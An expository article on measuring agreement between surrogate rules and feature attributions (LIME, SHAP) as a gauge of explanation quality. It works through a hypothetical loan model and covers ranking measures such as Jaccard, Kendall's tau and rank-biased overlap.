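# Agreement between surrogate rules and feature attributions as a measure of explanation quality

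## Rules, feature attributions and what makes an explanation good

Explainable machine learning is the study of how to explain what a trained model does in terms people can understand. The field exists because many widely used models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, carry out too many operations for anyone to follow a prediction by reading the model's parameters. An explainer is a method that explains such a model or one of its predictions.

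Surrogate rules and feature attribution are two common ways to explain a model's predictions on tabular data. Surrogate rules are if-then rules that imitate the model. Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. Some researchers grade explanations by rule-attribution agreement, which is how closely the features in the rules match the features with the largest scores. Whether this is a sensible measure depends on how the rules and scores are produced and on what people want from an explanation.

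### One loan decision, explained twice

A hypothetical loan model, simple enough to check by hand, assigns risk points based on five features of an application and denies the loan if they total 10 or more.

| Condition | Risk points |
| --- | --- |
| Two or more missed payments | 6 |
| Debts above 40% of income | 2 |
| Debts above 40% of income and income below 30,000 dollars | 4 more |
| Credit history shorter than three years | 1 |
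| Loan above 20,000 dollars | 1 |

An applicant asks to borrow 12,000 dollars. The applicant has three missed payments, debts at 45% of income, an income of 28,000 dollars and a two-year credit history. The points add up to 6 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 13, and the model denies the loan.

A rule can explain the denial: if an applicant has two or more missed payments, debts above 40% of income and an income below 30,000 dollars, then deny. Those three conditions are worth 12 points together, so the denial stands whatever the credit history and the loan amount. Remove any one of them and the guarantee fails. (A smallest set of feature values that guarantees a prediction in this way is an abductive explanation.)

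Attribution scores can explain the same denial. Missed payments get 6, debts 4, income 2, credit history 1 and loan amount 0, which again adds up to 13. The attribution ranking sorts the features by the size of their scores, and the top-k features are the first k. Here the top three are the three features in the rule, so the two explanations agree. Each still gives an applicant information that the other leaves out. The rule gives the 30,000-dollar threshold, and the scores show that missed payments weigh three times as much as income.

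### Where surrogate rules come from

The demand for surrogate rules came from neural networks and predates the current interest in explanation. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method to 1988. Researchers classify the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box, records its outputs for many inputs and fits rules to those pairs. A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them until only input features remain. Eclectic methods also examine the units, but their rules link inputs directly to outputs.

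Using a network's hidden layers does not always improve the extracted rules much. *CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) presents a pedagogical and a decompositional version of one rule extractor. The decompositional version starts from the pedagogical rules, searches each hidden layer for rules that predict where those rules go wrong, rewrites them in terms of the inputs, and keeps a new rule only if it improves the surrogate. Both versions were tested on the FICO data, which contains 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. The pedagogical version matched the network's output on 91.1% of cases with about four rules, and the decompositional version matched it on 92.4% with about five. RIPPER, an older rule learner fitted to the same network outputs, needed about 99 rules to reach 88.8%. On an easy synthetic task, using the hidden layers brought no improvement.

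All of these rule sets are global, meaning that they describe the model's behaviour across every case, whereas a local explanation covers one prediction. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposed LORE, a method that derives a local rule from a small decision tree. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate artificial neighbours of the case, half with the same model output as the case and half with the opposite output, and grows the tree on these neighbours. The explanation is the path from the root to the leaf where the case lands. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan, and the path gives the rule "age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900: deny". Other paths through the same tree show which changes would have reversed the decision.

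*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) finds rules without using a tree. An anchor is a rule that holds for the case being explained and nearly always keeps the model's output the same, however the other features vary. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To test a candidate, the program holds the rule's conditions fixed, draws the rest of the row from data, and runs the model on the result. It runs the most tests on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart and keeps the ten best for the next round. Of the rules that keep the output the same often enough, usually at least 95% of the time, it returns the one that applies most widely.

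For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor for a "bad loan" prediction was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For scores between 649 and 699, the anchor for a "good loan" also needed a condition on the loan amount. Cases near the model's decision boundary give much clumsier rules. In an income dataset, the model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over 50,000 dollars, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, which hardly anyone else would meet.

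### Coverage, precision and fidelity

Three numbers describe how well a rule copies a model. Coverage is the share of cases the rule applies to. Precision is the share of those cases where the model gives the same output as the rule. Fidelity is the share of all cases where the surrogate and the model give the same output.

Suppose 200 people apply to the invented lender. Fifty of them have repeated missed payments and high debts, and 40 of those 50 also have a low income. The model denies all 40. Five of the other ten have short credit histories and large loans that bring them to exactly 10 points, and the model denies them too. It approves everyone else. We can compare the three-condition rule with a shorter one that leaves out income. Each rule denies the applicants it covers and approves the rest.

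| Conditions in the rule | Coverage | Precision | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments, debts, income | 40/200 = 20% | 40/40 = 100% | 195/200 = 97.5% |
| Missed payments, debts | 50/200 = 25% | 45/50 = 90% | 195/200 = 97.5% |

The longer rule misses five denials and the shorter one adds five wrong ones, so they tie on fidelity.

These figures depend on which cases go into the count. In Anchors the count runs over altered versions of the case. If *x* is the case, *f* the model, *A* the rule and *D* the distribution from which the program draws altered cases *z*, then

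$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\right],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right],$$

where *A(z)* is 1 if the rule applies to *z* and 0 otherwise. LORE has a similar complication. On data about criminal defendants, Guidotti and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.992 for their local trees and 0.935 for one global tree, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they scored each tree on the cases they had used to grow it, and the local trees' cases were artificial neighbours of a single person. The rule taken from a local tree, scored only on the neighbours it covers, reached 0.937.

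Even so, local surrogates can be expected to have some advantage. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a three-way trade-off between fidelity, complexity and coverage. A surrogate that has to imitate the model only in a small region can be simpler, closer to the model, or both, but it applies to fewer cases.

High fidelity also does not show that the model is accurate. On the FICO data, the network classified only slightly more than 70% of applicants correctly, and rules that matched its predictions in 92.4% of cases classified 71.4% of applicants correctly.

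### How LIME and SHAP score features

LIME, the earlier method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), also fits a local surrogate, but a linear one. It makes many variants of the case by switching random subsets of its features off, gets the model's output for each variant, weights the variants by how close they are to the original, and fits a linear model with only a few nonzero coefficients. Those coefficients are the attribution scores. In symbols, LIME looks for

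$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\text{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where *G* is the set of simple models it may choose from, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, $\pi_x$ sets what counts as near, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity.

The size of the neighbourhood used to fit a local surrogate can reverse the apparent effect of a feature. In a two-feature experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted linear surrogates around one case in neighbourhoods of different sizes. One feature's coefficient was positive in the widest neighbourhood and negative in the narrower ones.

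SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Here the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit. The score of feature *i* is

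$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

*D* is now the set of all features, *S* is any group of them without *i*, and *v(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* are present. A feature's score is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

The scores for the denied applicant come from this formula, with each absent feature set to its value for a reference applicant who has no risk points. Adding the low income contributes 4 points if the high debts are already present and nothing if they are not. Debts come before income in half of all orders, so income scores 2. Debts always add 2 points of their own and add 4 more in the half of the orders where income comes first, so they score 4. Missed payments always add 6 and the short credit history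 always adds 1. Five features form 32 possible groups, and each further feature doubles that number, so software for larger models usually estimates the scores or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) established the Shapley formula in machine learning. It showed that LIME and several other methods share one form, a baseline plus a sum of feature scores, and that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within that form. The baseline and scores must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must score zero. The third condition is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the variants of the input are weighted in one particular way, but LIME's usual weights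 are chosen by convention and give different scores.

The uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what "absent" means. Suppose the invented lender uses a different reference applicant, who also has high debts but has a good income, and so starts with 2 points. Income now scores 4, and debts score 0 because the two applicants' debts no longer differ in a way that affects the model's output. Although the model and its decision are unchanged, debts have dropped from second place to the bottom of the ranking and credit history has entered the top three, so the ranking no longer matches the three-condition rule.

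Chen and colleagues describe two common ways to avoid relying on one reference. Marginal Shapley values average over replacement values drawn from the whole dataset. Conditional Shapley values average only over replacements from cases that resemble the applicant on the features already present. The conditional version spreads credit among correlated features, so a feature that the model never uses can still get a score.

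SHAP and LIME scores are local, so to rank features for the whole model, an analyst combines the scores from many predictions, for example by averaging their absolute values. A feature near the top of that ranking may have played no part in a particular applicant's denial, which may have been decided by a feature far down the list.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

People praise explanations for different qualities. Fidelity, as discussed above, concerns outputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reports what the model relied on, and plausibility is whether it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility, and that this is dangerous. Some papers add to the confusion by using "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.

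The two loan rules show why fidelity is not enough to judge an explanation. Both have a fidelity of 97.5%, but only one contains income, which the model uses. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate can perform almost identically to a model and use completely different features. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), this usually happens because variables are correlated, so one can replace another as a predictor.

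Human approval is even weaker evidence that an explanation describes how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could trust the model whenever the highlights looked sensible, even though every highlight would be false as an account of how the model works. The same caution applies to real user studies. When Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, which is evidence of plausibility. The students also predicted the models' outputs more accurately with anchors in most of the comparisons. This result is more useful, but it still concerns outputs, so it is closer to fidelity.

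In lending, faithfulness is also a legal matter. A US creditor that rejects an applicant must give the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that picks the reasons by Shapley value, measured against an approved reference applicant much like the one above. If a rejection notice is plausible but wrong, the applicant may spend a year fixing something that played no part in the decision.

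Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to check. We can measure fidelity by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the model's, and plausibility by asking people. Checking faithfulness directly requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features the model used, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026) states that none exists for real tabular data. People can't supply it either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one, and labels written by humans reflect what the model ought to have used.

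Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, often by changing the input and watching the output, but these tests can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one explanation of the loan denial names missed payments and income, and another names missed payments and credit history. One test resets the named features to the reference values, and a larger drop in the score counts as better. Resetting missed payments and income removes 10 of the 13 points, while resetting missed payments and credit history removes only 7, so the explanation with income does better. Another test keeps only the named features, and a higher remaining score counts as better. Keeping missed payments and income preserves 6 points, while keeping missed payments and credit history preserves 7, so the explanation with credit history does better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established criteria,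 including the two on which these tests are modelled, can reverse each other's rankings in this way, and conclude that choosing a test is not a neutral measurement decision.

Rule-attribution agreement looks attractive because it requires only a model and two explainers, with no ground truth or human judges. Hemker and colleagues have proposed a version of it, called feature alignment, to check alongside fidelity. The question is whether a match between the features in the rules and those ranked highest by the attribution method can substitute for faithfulness, which nobody can check directly.

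## How agreement between rules and attributions is measured

To compare rules with SHAP or LIME scores, an analyst first turns both into lists of features. The analyst then decides how much of each list to compare, picks a formula for measuring agreement, and averages the results over many cases. There is no standard procedure, and the same rules and scores can appear to agree well or badly depending on these choices.

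### Turning rules into a list of features

The invented lender is a convenient test because two rules reproduce its decisions exactly. The first is the three-condition rule on missed payments, debts and income, which covers 40 of the 200 applicants. The second denies applicants who have repeated missed payments, high debts, a short credit history and a large loan. Suppose it covers ten applicants, five of whom also satisfy the first rule. The lender approves everyone else. The simplest way to convert the rules into feature scores is to record whether each feature appears in any rule. Another is to count the rules that contain it, and a third is to weight each rule in that count by the number of applicants it covers.

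| Conversion | Missed payments | Debts | Income | Credit history | Loan amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency weighted by coverage | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Checking whether a feature is present in the rules is useless here because every feature appears in at least one. Presence works better for single cases. The applicant with three missed payments satisfies only the first rule, so the features for that case are missed payments, debts and income. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) use this approach in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, collecting the distinct features in the rule that explains each case.

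A set has no order, though, and neither does a rule, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A". One way to get an order is to remove each feature's conditions in turn and see how much worse the rule becomes. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, define the relevance of feature *v* to rule *R* as

$$\text{relevance}(v,R)=\bigl[\text{error}(R_{-v})-\text{error}(R)\bigr]\cdot\text{covering}(R),$$

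where $R_{-v}$ is the rule without its conditions on *v*. Covering is the share of cases in the rule's own class that satisfy the rule, and error is the share of cases outside that class that satisfy it.

The lender's first rule covers 40 of the 45 denied applicants and none of the 155 approved ones. Without the income condition, it would also cover five approved applicants. Suppose it would cover 15 without the missed-payments condition and 30 without the debts condition. The relevance scores are then 0.17 for debts, 0.09 for missed payments and 0.03 for income. Debts rank first, although missed payments carry more risk points. The scores depend on how many approved applicants each condition excludes, and that number depends on who applies as well as on the model.

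RuleFit fits a linear model whose terms are rules and single features, and it divides each rule's effect equally among the features in the rule. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a rule dampens a feature's effect, so the feature's importance should fall, but RuleFit's measure of it rises.

Another way to measure agreement is to run the attribution method on the surrogate instead of reading features from the text of its rules. An online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes it as typical to compute SHAP scores for the surrogate and the original model on the same inputs, then average the overlap of their top features.

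Even this can go wrong when the two models have different kinds of output. The lender's rules output only "deny" or "approve". Starting from the risk-free reference applicant, that output changes only when missed payments, debts and income all take the values of the applicant with three missed payments. The Shapley formula therefore gives each feature one third, whereas the model's risk points gave them 6, 4 and 2. The surrogate matches the model on every decision, but its explanation has a three-way tie and the model's has a clear order, because one explains a decision and the other a point total. Before interpreting a disagreement, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

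### Ranking the attributions

Feature attributions seem easier to rank because they are already numbers. Analysts usually sort them by absolute value, so a feature that pushes strongly against a denial ranks as high as one that pushes just as strongly for it.

Measuring agreement also requires deciding what counts as one feature. Software often splits a category such as occupation into a separate yes-or-no column for each job. If SHAP scores these columns separately, occupation may rank lower because its contribution is spread over a dozen entries. A rule that mentions any job, however, still counts as using occupation.

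SHAP's feature ranking can also change from one run to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each prediction, each time drawing a new sample of 100 rows to fill in for absent features. On a large credit dataset with one type of neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place in about 96 to 97% of runs. When an analyst compares fixed rules with a single SHAP run, the measured agreement may therefore reflect chance variation in that run.

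### Formulas from a study of practitioners

Krishna, Han and colleagues introduced several of the usual formulas in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). To learn when two attribution methods disagree, they first held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

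Of the participants, 84% counted different top features as disagreement, 76% counted opposite signs, 72% counted a different order among the top features, and 64% counted a different relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost all (24 of 25) thought the numerical scores of different methods were not directly comparable. This is a fair reason to compare ranks instead, since LIME and SHAP compute their scores so differently.

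Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Write $T_k(a)$ for the top-*k* features of explanation *a*, and $r_a(s)$ for the position of feature *s* in it. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FA}_k(a,b)=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both:

$$\text{RA}_k(a,b)=\frac{|\{s\in T_k(a)\cap T_k(b): r_a(s)=r_b(s)\}|}{k}.$$

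Sign agreement asks for the same direction of effect instead:

$$\text{SA}_k(a,b)=\frac{|\{s\in T_k(a)\cap T_k(b): \text{sign}_a(s)=\text{sign}_b(s)\}|}{k}.$$

Signed rank agreement requires a feature to have the same rank and the same sign in both explanations. The other two measures use a list of features that the user cares about. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

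Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six attribution methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings on multiple cases. In an online study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary heuristic, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

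Feature agreement and sign agreement were described above as ways to compare attributions with each other. Feature agreement is easy to apply to rules as well, but sign agreement is not, because a condition such as "income between 20,000 and 30,000 dollars" has no sign. One workable convention is to treat every condition in a rule that predicts denial as favouring denial, and to check whether the attribution scores of the same features also favour it.

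### Choosing *k* and measuring overlap

Many papers use the Jaccard index in place of feature agreement. It divides the shared features by all the features that appear in either set:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two sets of three features have two in common, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their Jaccard index is 2/4, so the two measures are not interchangeable. "Overlap" can also refer to a property of the rule set alone. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, uses the word for how often several rules cover the same case or repeat similar conditions, and less overlap in this sense is better.

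The feature rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C differ by two swaps between neighbours. They have the same set of top *k* features when *k* is 2 or 4, but not when *k* is 1 or 3.

| Measure | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Jaccard index | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *k* equals the number of features, feature agreement is always 1. An analyst who tries several values of *k* and reports only the best result can therefore make the rankings being compared look identical.

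A natural choice for *k* is the number of distinct features in the rule. Kozielski and colleagues take that many features from the top of the model's ranking, then compute the Jaccard index, which they call inclusion. This avoids penalising short rules. If *k* were fixed at five, a three-feature rule could never score above 3/5. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), which compares explanations of text classifiers, allows lists of unequal length and counts the surplus items as mismatches.

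The cut-off can also fall between tied features. Relative to the second reference applicant, who already had high debts, debts and loan amount both score 0, so a top four must include one of them. All three features of the first rule are in the top four if the software picks debts, but only two are if it picks loan amount.

### Kendall's tau and tied features

Kendall's tau compares whole orders by looking at every pair of features. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings, *D* pairs are in opposite orders and there are *n* features, then

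$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For the two rankings above, four pairs agree and two disagree, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. A swap at the bottom lowers tau as much as a swap at the top, which is a drawback if people read only the first few features.

Rankings made from rules have many ties. In the frequency row for the lender, missed payments and debts tie for first place and the other three features tie for third. The attribution ranking is missed payments, debts, income, credit history and loan amount. Of the ten pairs of features, six are untied in both rankings, and the rankings agree on all six. If the software breaks ties by column order, tau is 1 when the columns follow the attribution ranking and 0.2 when they run in the reverse order.

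Statisticians have two standard remedies. Tau-a is the average over all ways of breaking the ties, here 6/10 = 0.6. Tau-b also allows for the pairs that ties leave without an order:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{U_a\,U_b}},$$

where $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the numbers of pairs that each ranking leaves untied. For the lender this is $6/\sqrt{6\cdot 10}$, or about 0.77. *MCIR* (2026) reports tau-b beside a top-*k* Jaccard measure when it compares two versions of its own feature scores.

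### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, gives the top of a list more weight. It measures the overlap of the first feature in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and takes a weighted sum:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}p^{\,i-1}A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the share of features that the two lists have in common in their first *i* places. The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights shrink. The average depth of the comparison is 1/(1 − *p*), which is ten places for *p* = 0.9. Hemker and colleagues use RBO for the feature alignment score mentioned earlier.

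For A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C the overlaps are 0, 1, 2/3 and 1. With *p* = 0.9, the sum over four places is

$$0.1\times\left(0+0.9\times 1+0.81\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.729\times 1\right)\approx 0.217.$$

Two identical lists would score only 0.344 on the same sum, so 0.217 is less poor than it looks. The formula assumes endless lists, such as search results, and places most of the weight beyond the fourth place. Dividing 0.217 by 0.344 gives a rescaled score of about 0.63. The usual alternative assumes that the overlap at the last place would continue forever, which adds $p^4A_4$, or 0.656, to the sum.

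| Ranking compared with A, B, C, D | Sum over four places | Rescaled | With the added term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | 0.344 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, D, C | 0.217 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Random order (average) | 0.204 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.127 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Two opposite rankings score 0.78 in the last column. Both lists contain the same four features, so they overlap completely by the end, and *p* = 0.9 gives the end a lot of weight. Random orders average 0.86, only 0.01 below the second row's RBO of 0.87. RBO figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the value of *p*, the number of features and how the software handled the end of the list. Hwang and colleagues set *p* to 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of features. For four features *p* is 0.75, which lowers the second row's score to 0.70 and the random average to 0.68.

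Ties also affect rank-biased overlap (RBO). *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes three versions of RBO for different situations. One treats tied items as truly equal. Another averages over the possible orders, as tau-a does. The third corrects for the information that ties remove, so that a ranking compared with itself always scores 1. In simulated rankings with about half the items tied, the treatment of ties changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 70% of comparisons. Corsi and Urbano advise against breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as an item's identifier, because this puts tied items in the same artificial order in both lists, which inflates the score.

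### How much agreement chance produces

If a rule names *k* features picked at random from *d*, each of the attribution's top-*k* features has a probability of *k*/*d* of appearing in the rule, so expected feature agreement is *k*/*d*. For three features out of five, that is 0.6. With only five features to choose from, the two sets must share at least one, and 70% of random picks share two or more.

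The chance level also differs between measures. Two random orders of *d* features have an expected rank agreement of 1/*d* and, on average, agree on half of all pairs. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features in the data on defendants, where chance gives a feature agreement of 0.71 and a rank agreement of 0.14. They found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise order than for the other measures, but at least part of that gap would appear between random rankings. They also found lower rank agreement on credit data with 20 features, where chance gives 0.05.

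A chance correction rescales the score so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected score}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{expected score}}.$$

Feature agreement can be corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories. If a rule shares two of an attribution's top three features, feature agreement is 0.67 however many features the dataset has. The corrected score is 0.17 with five features and 0.61 with 20.

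Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, study this correction in general and stress that its meaning depends on the model of chance. For rules and attributions, a baseline that picks features uniformly may set the expected agreement too low. If every rule for a denial and every top-three list contains missed payments and debts, pairing one applicant's rule with another applicant's attributions gives a feature agreement of at least 0.67. Measured against such shuffled pairs, a score of 0.67 is no evidence that the explanations match for the individual applicant. Lippitt and colleagues also show that a baseline built from the observed data can break the correction, as in one example where the corrected score can never rise above 0.

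Hwang and colleagues use a different reference: the average distance between two rankings made by slightly perturbing one shared ranking, calculated over 20,000 simulated pairs. Exceeding this reference shows that two explanations differ by more than a modest amount of noise, whereas beating a uniform baseline shows that they agree more than chance would produce. For the neural network on the large credit dataset, 49% of comparisons between SHAP runs exceeded the reference for the top three features. When distance was measured between the raw scores, with a separate reference, the share rounded to 0%. Replacing the randomly drawn rows with cluster centres made the results vary much less, but in 78 to 90% of comparisons the top three differed from those computed with the full training data by more than the reference.

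These papers compare SHAP runs, search results or category labels, so anyone who wants a chance-corrected score for agreement between rules and attributions has to choose and justify a baseline.

### Short rules and averages

Nearly every measure works poorly for rules with one condition. With *k* = 1, feature agreement and the Jaccard index can only be 0 or 1. A rule that uses the second most important of 50 features gets the same 0 as a rule that uses the least important. Tau is undefined because a single feature forms no pairs, which makes the formula 0/0.

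Tau is undefined for a rule with only one condition. The analyst can leave such rules out or assign them a value, and the choice can change the average greatly. Suppose 40 of 100 rules have one condition and the other 60 have an average tau of 0.5. The overall average is 0.5 if the one-condition rules are left out, 0.3 if they count as 0 and 0.7 if they count as 1.

Tau can take only a few values for slightly longer rules too. With two untied features it is −1 or 1, and with three it is −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. For rules that imitated random forests and were learned without using a feature ranking, Kozielski and colleagues report a mean tau of 0.11, a median of 0 and an upper quartile of 1. A median of exactly 0 suggests that many cases got a 0 by convention, although longer rules can also have a tau of 0. The quartiles are useful because the mean alone would suggest uniformly weak agreement.

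Some cases have no rule to compare with their attributions. The lender approves 155 of the 200 applicants because neither denial rule applies to them. If the rules matched the attributions perfectly for all 45 denied applicants, the average agreement would be 1 over the denied applicants but 0.225 over all 200, with the approved ones counted as 0. Five applicants satisfy both rules, which together contain every feature. Because *k* varies with the length of the rule, a raw average also mixes cases with different chance levels. Correcting each case for chance before averaging avoids this.

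Combining the explanations before comparing them can give a different score from comparing them for each applicant. Suppose the rule for one applicant uses income and the attributions rank debts first, while the rule for a second applicant uses debts and the attributions rank income first. Agreement is 0 for each applicant. Across both applicants combined, the rules and the attributions each include income and debts, so agreement is 1.

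### What the scores leave out

All of these measures ignore thresholds. A rule that denies applicants with incomes below 30,000 dollars gets the same score as one with a limit of 90,000 dollars, although the two rules would lead to very different advice for an applicant. Most of the measures also ignore the direction of a condition. If someone reversed the first rule by mistake, so that it denied people with incomes above 30,000 dollars, its feature agreement, Jaccard index, tau and RBO could all stay the same. Only the signed measures could detect the mistake, and only if the analyst based each condition's sign on its direction. They would miss it if the analyst followed the convention of treating every condition in a denial rule as favouring denial.

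The way conditions combine is also lost. "Missed payments and high debts" and "missed payments or high debts" name the same features, but the second rule denies more people. Sirocchi and Verda tested whether an importance ranking can reveal such a difference. They made datasets of 2,000 rows and eight features. In some, the outcome was positive if at least one relevant feature fell in its interval. In others, it was positive if most relevant features exceeded a threshold. They trained decision trees, turned them into rules and computed a standard importance score for each feature. The score separated relevant features from irrelevant ones, but did not show whether the relevant ones affected the outcome alone or together.

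Their alternative is a table with an entry for every pair of features, which is large when both matter to the same rule, and a diagonal entry for each feature by itself. In this table, the two kinds of dataset looked clearly different, with large diagonal entries in the first and large entries between features in the second. Adding up each row gives an ordinary importance score that can be used in any of the formulas above, but the sum no longer shows which features mattered together.

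## Why agreement might indicate a good explanation

A surrogate can copy a model's outputs without using the same features, so it makes sense to compare the features as well. Agreement might also be evidence that both explanations are right, since two methods that make unrelated mistakes will rarely make the same one. It can also be measured without anyone labelling the correct explanation. These arguments are reasonable, but their strength depends on what the rules and the attributions have in common.

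### Equal outputs, different reasons

Suppose the invented lender's application form also asks about overdraft fees. The model ignores the answer, but in the lender's records everyone with two or more missed payments has paid overdraft fees and nobody else has. A surrogate rule could then use overdraft fees in place of missed payments and keep the same fidelity. It would fail on the first applicant who had paid a fee but missed no payments. Comparing the rule with marginal Shapley values would reveal the substitution, because these values are zero for any feature the model ignores.

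In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values*, Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris (2019) combined surrogates with Shapley values. Surrogates can imitate any model, but their explanations are approximate and not always trustworthy. Shapley values are more informative, but they can be computed exactly and efficiently only for models built from decision trees. To evaluate the combination, the paper proposed Top *j* Similarity, which measures how similar two Shapley explanations are.

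DFKI credits them with the top-feature overlap described earlier. Its catalogue calls this kind of check internal faithfulness and lists another version that compares counterfactuals, the changes to an input that would reverse each model's decision. *Unifying VXAI*, the review behind the catalogue, sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. It cites 34 publications for comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's, but only three for comparing their reasons. These figures count original proposals, not how often practitioners use either check.

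Comparing Shapley values for the surrogate and the model is cleaner than comparing rules with attributions. If the same explainer gives different results for the two, the cause must be a difference between the models or random variation in the explainer. Rules and SHAP scores can also differ because they describe a model in different ways. Even the cleaner comparison requires both models to give the same kind of output, as the lender's three-way tie showed.

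Engineers face a similar problem when they explain slow computer simulations. They often train a fast surrogate, which can be any predictive model and not just a set of rules, on a limited number of runs and then explain the surrogate. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) warns that several surrogates can be equally accurate but have completely different attributions, which it calls the Rashōmon effect. Engineers who choose a surrogate by accuracy alone may therefore base a design on one of its quirks.

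In one example, Saves and colleagues used a simulation of residential segregation in which agents move if too many of their neighbours are of a different type. They trained 16 surrogates on 50 combinations of settings, with five runs of each. One task was to predict whether the agents would eventually stop moving. Linear regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had the same classification score to two decimal places and classified 909 and 910 simulations correctly. But linear regression correctly identified 12 more of the simulations that settled and 13 fewer of those that did not, so the two surrogates gave different outputs for at least 25 simulations. Surrogates can therefore be equally accurate but differ in their outputs, as well as in how they reach them.

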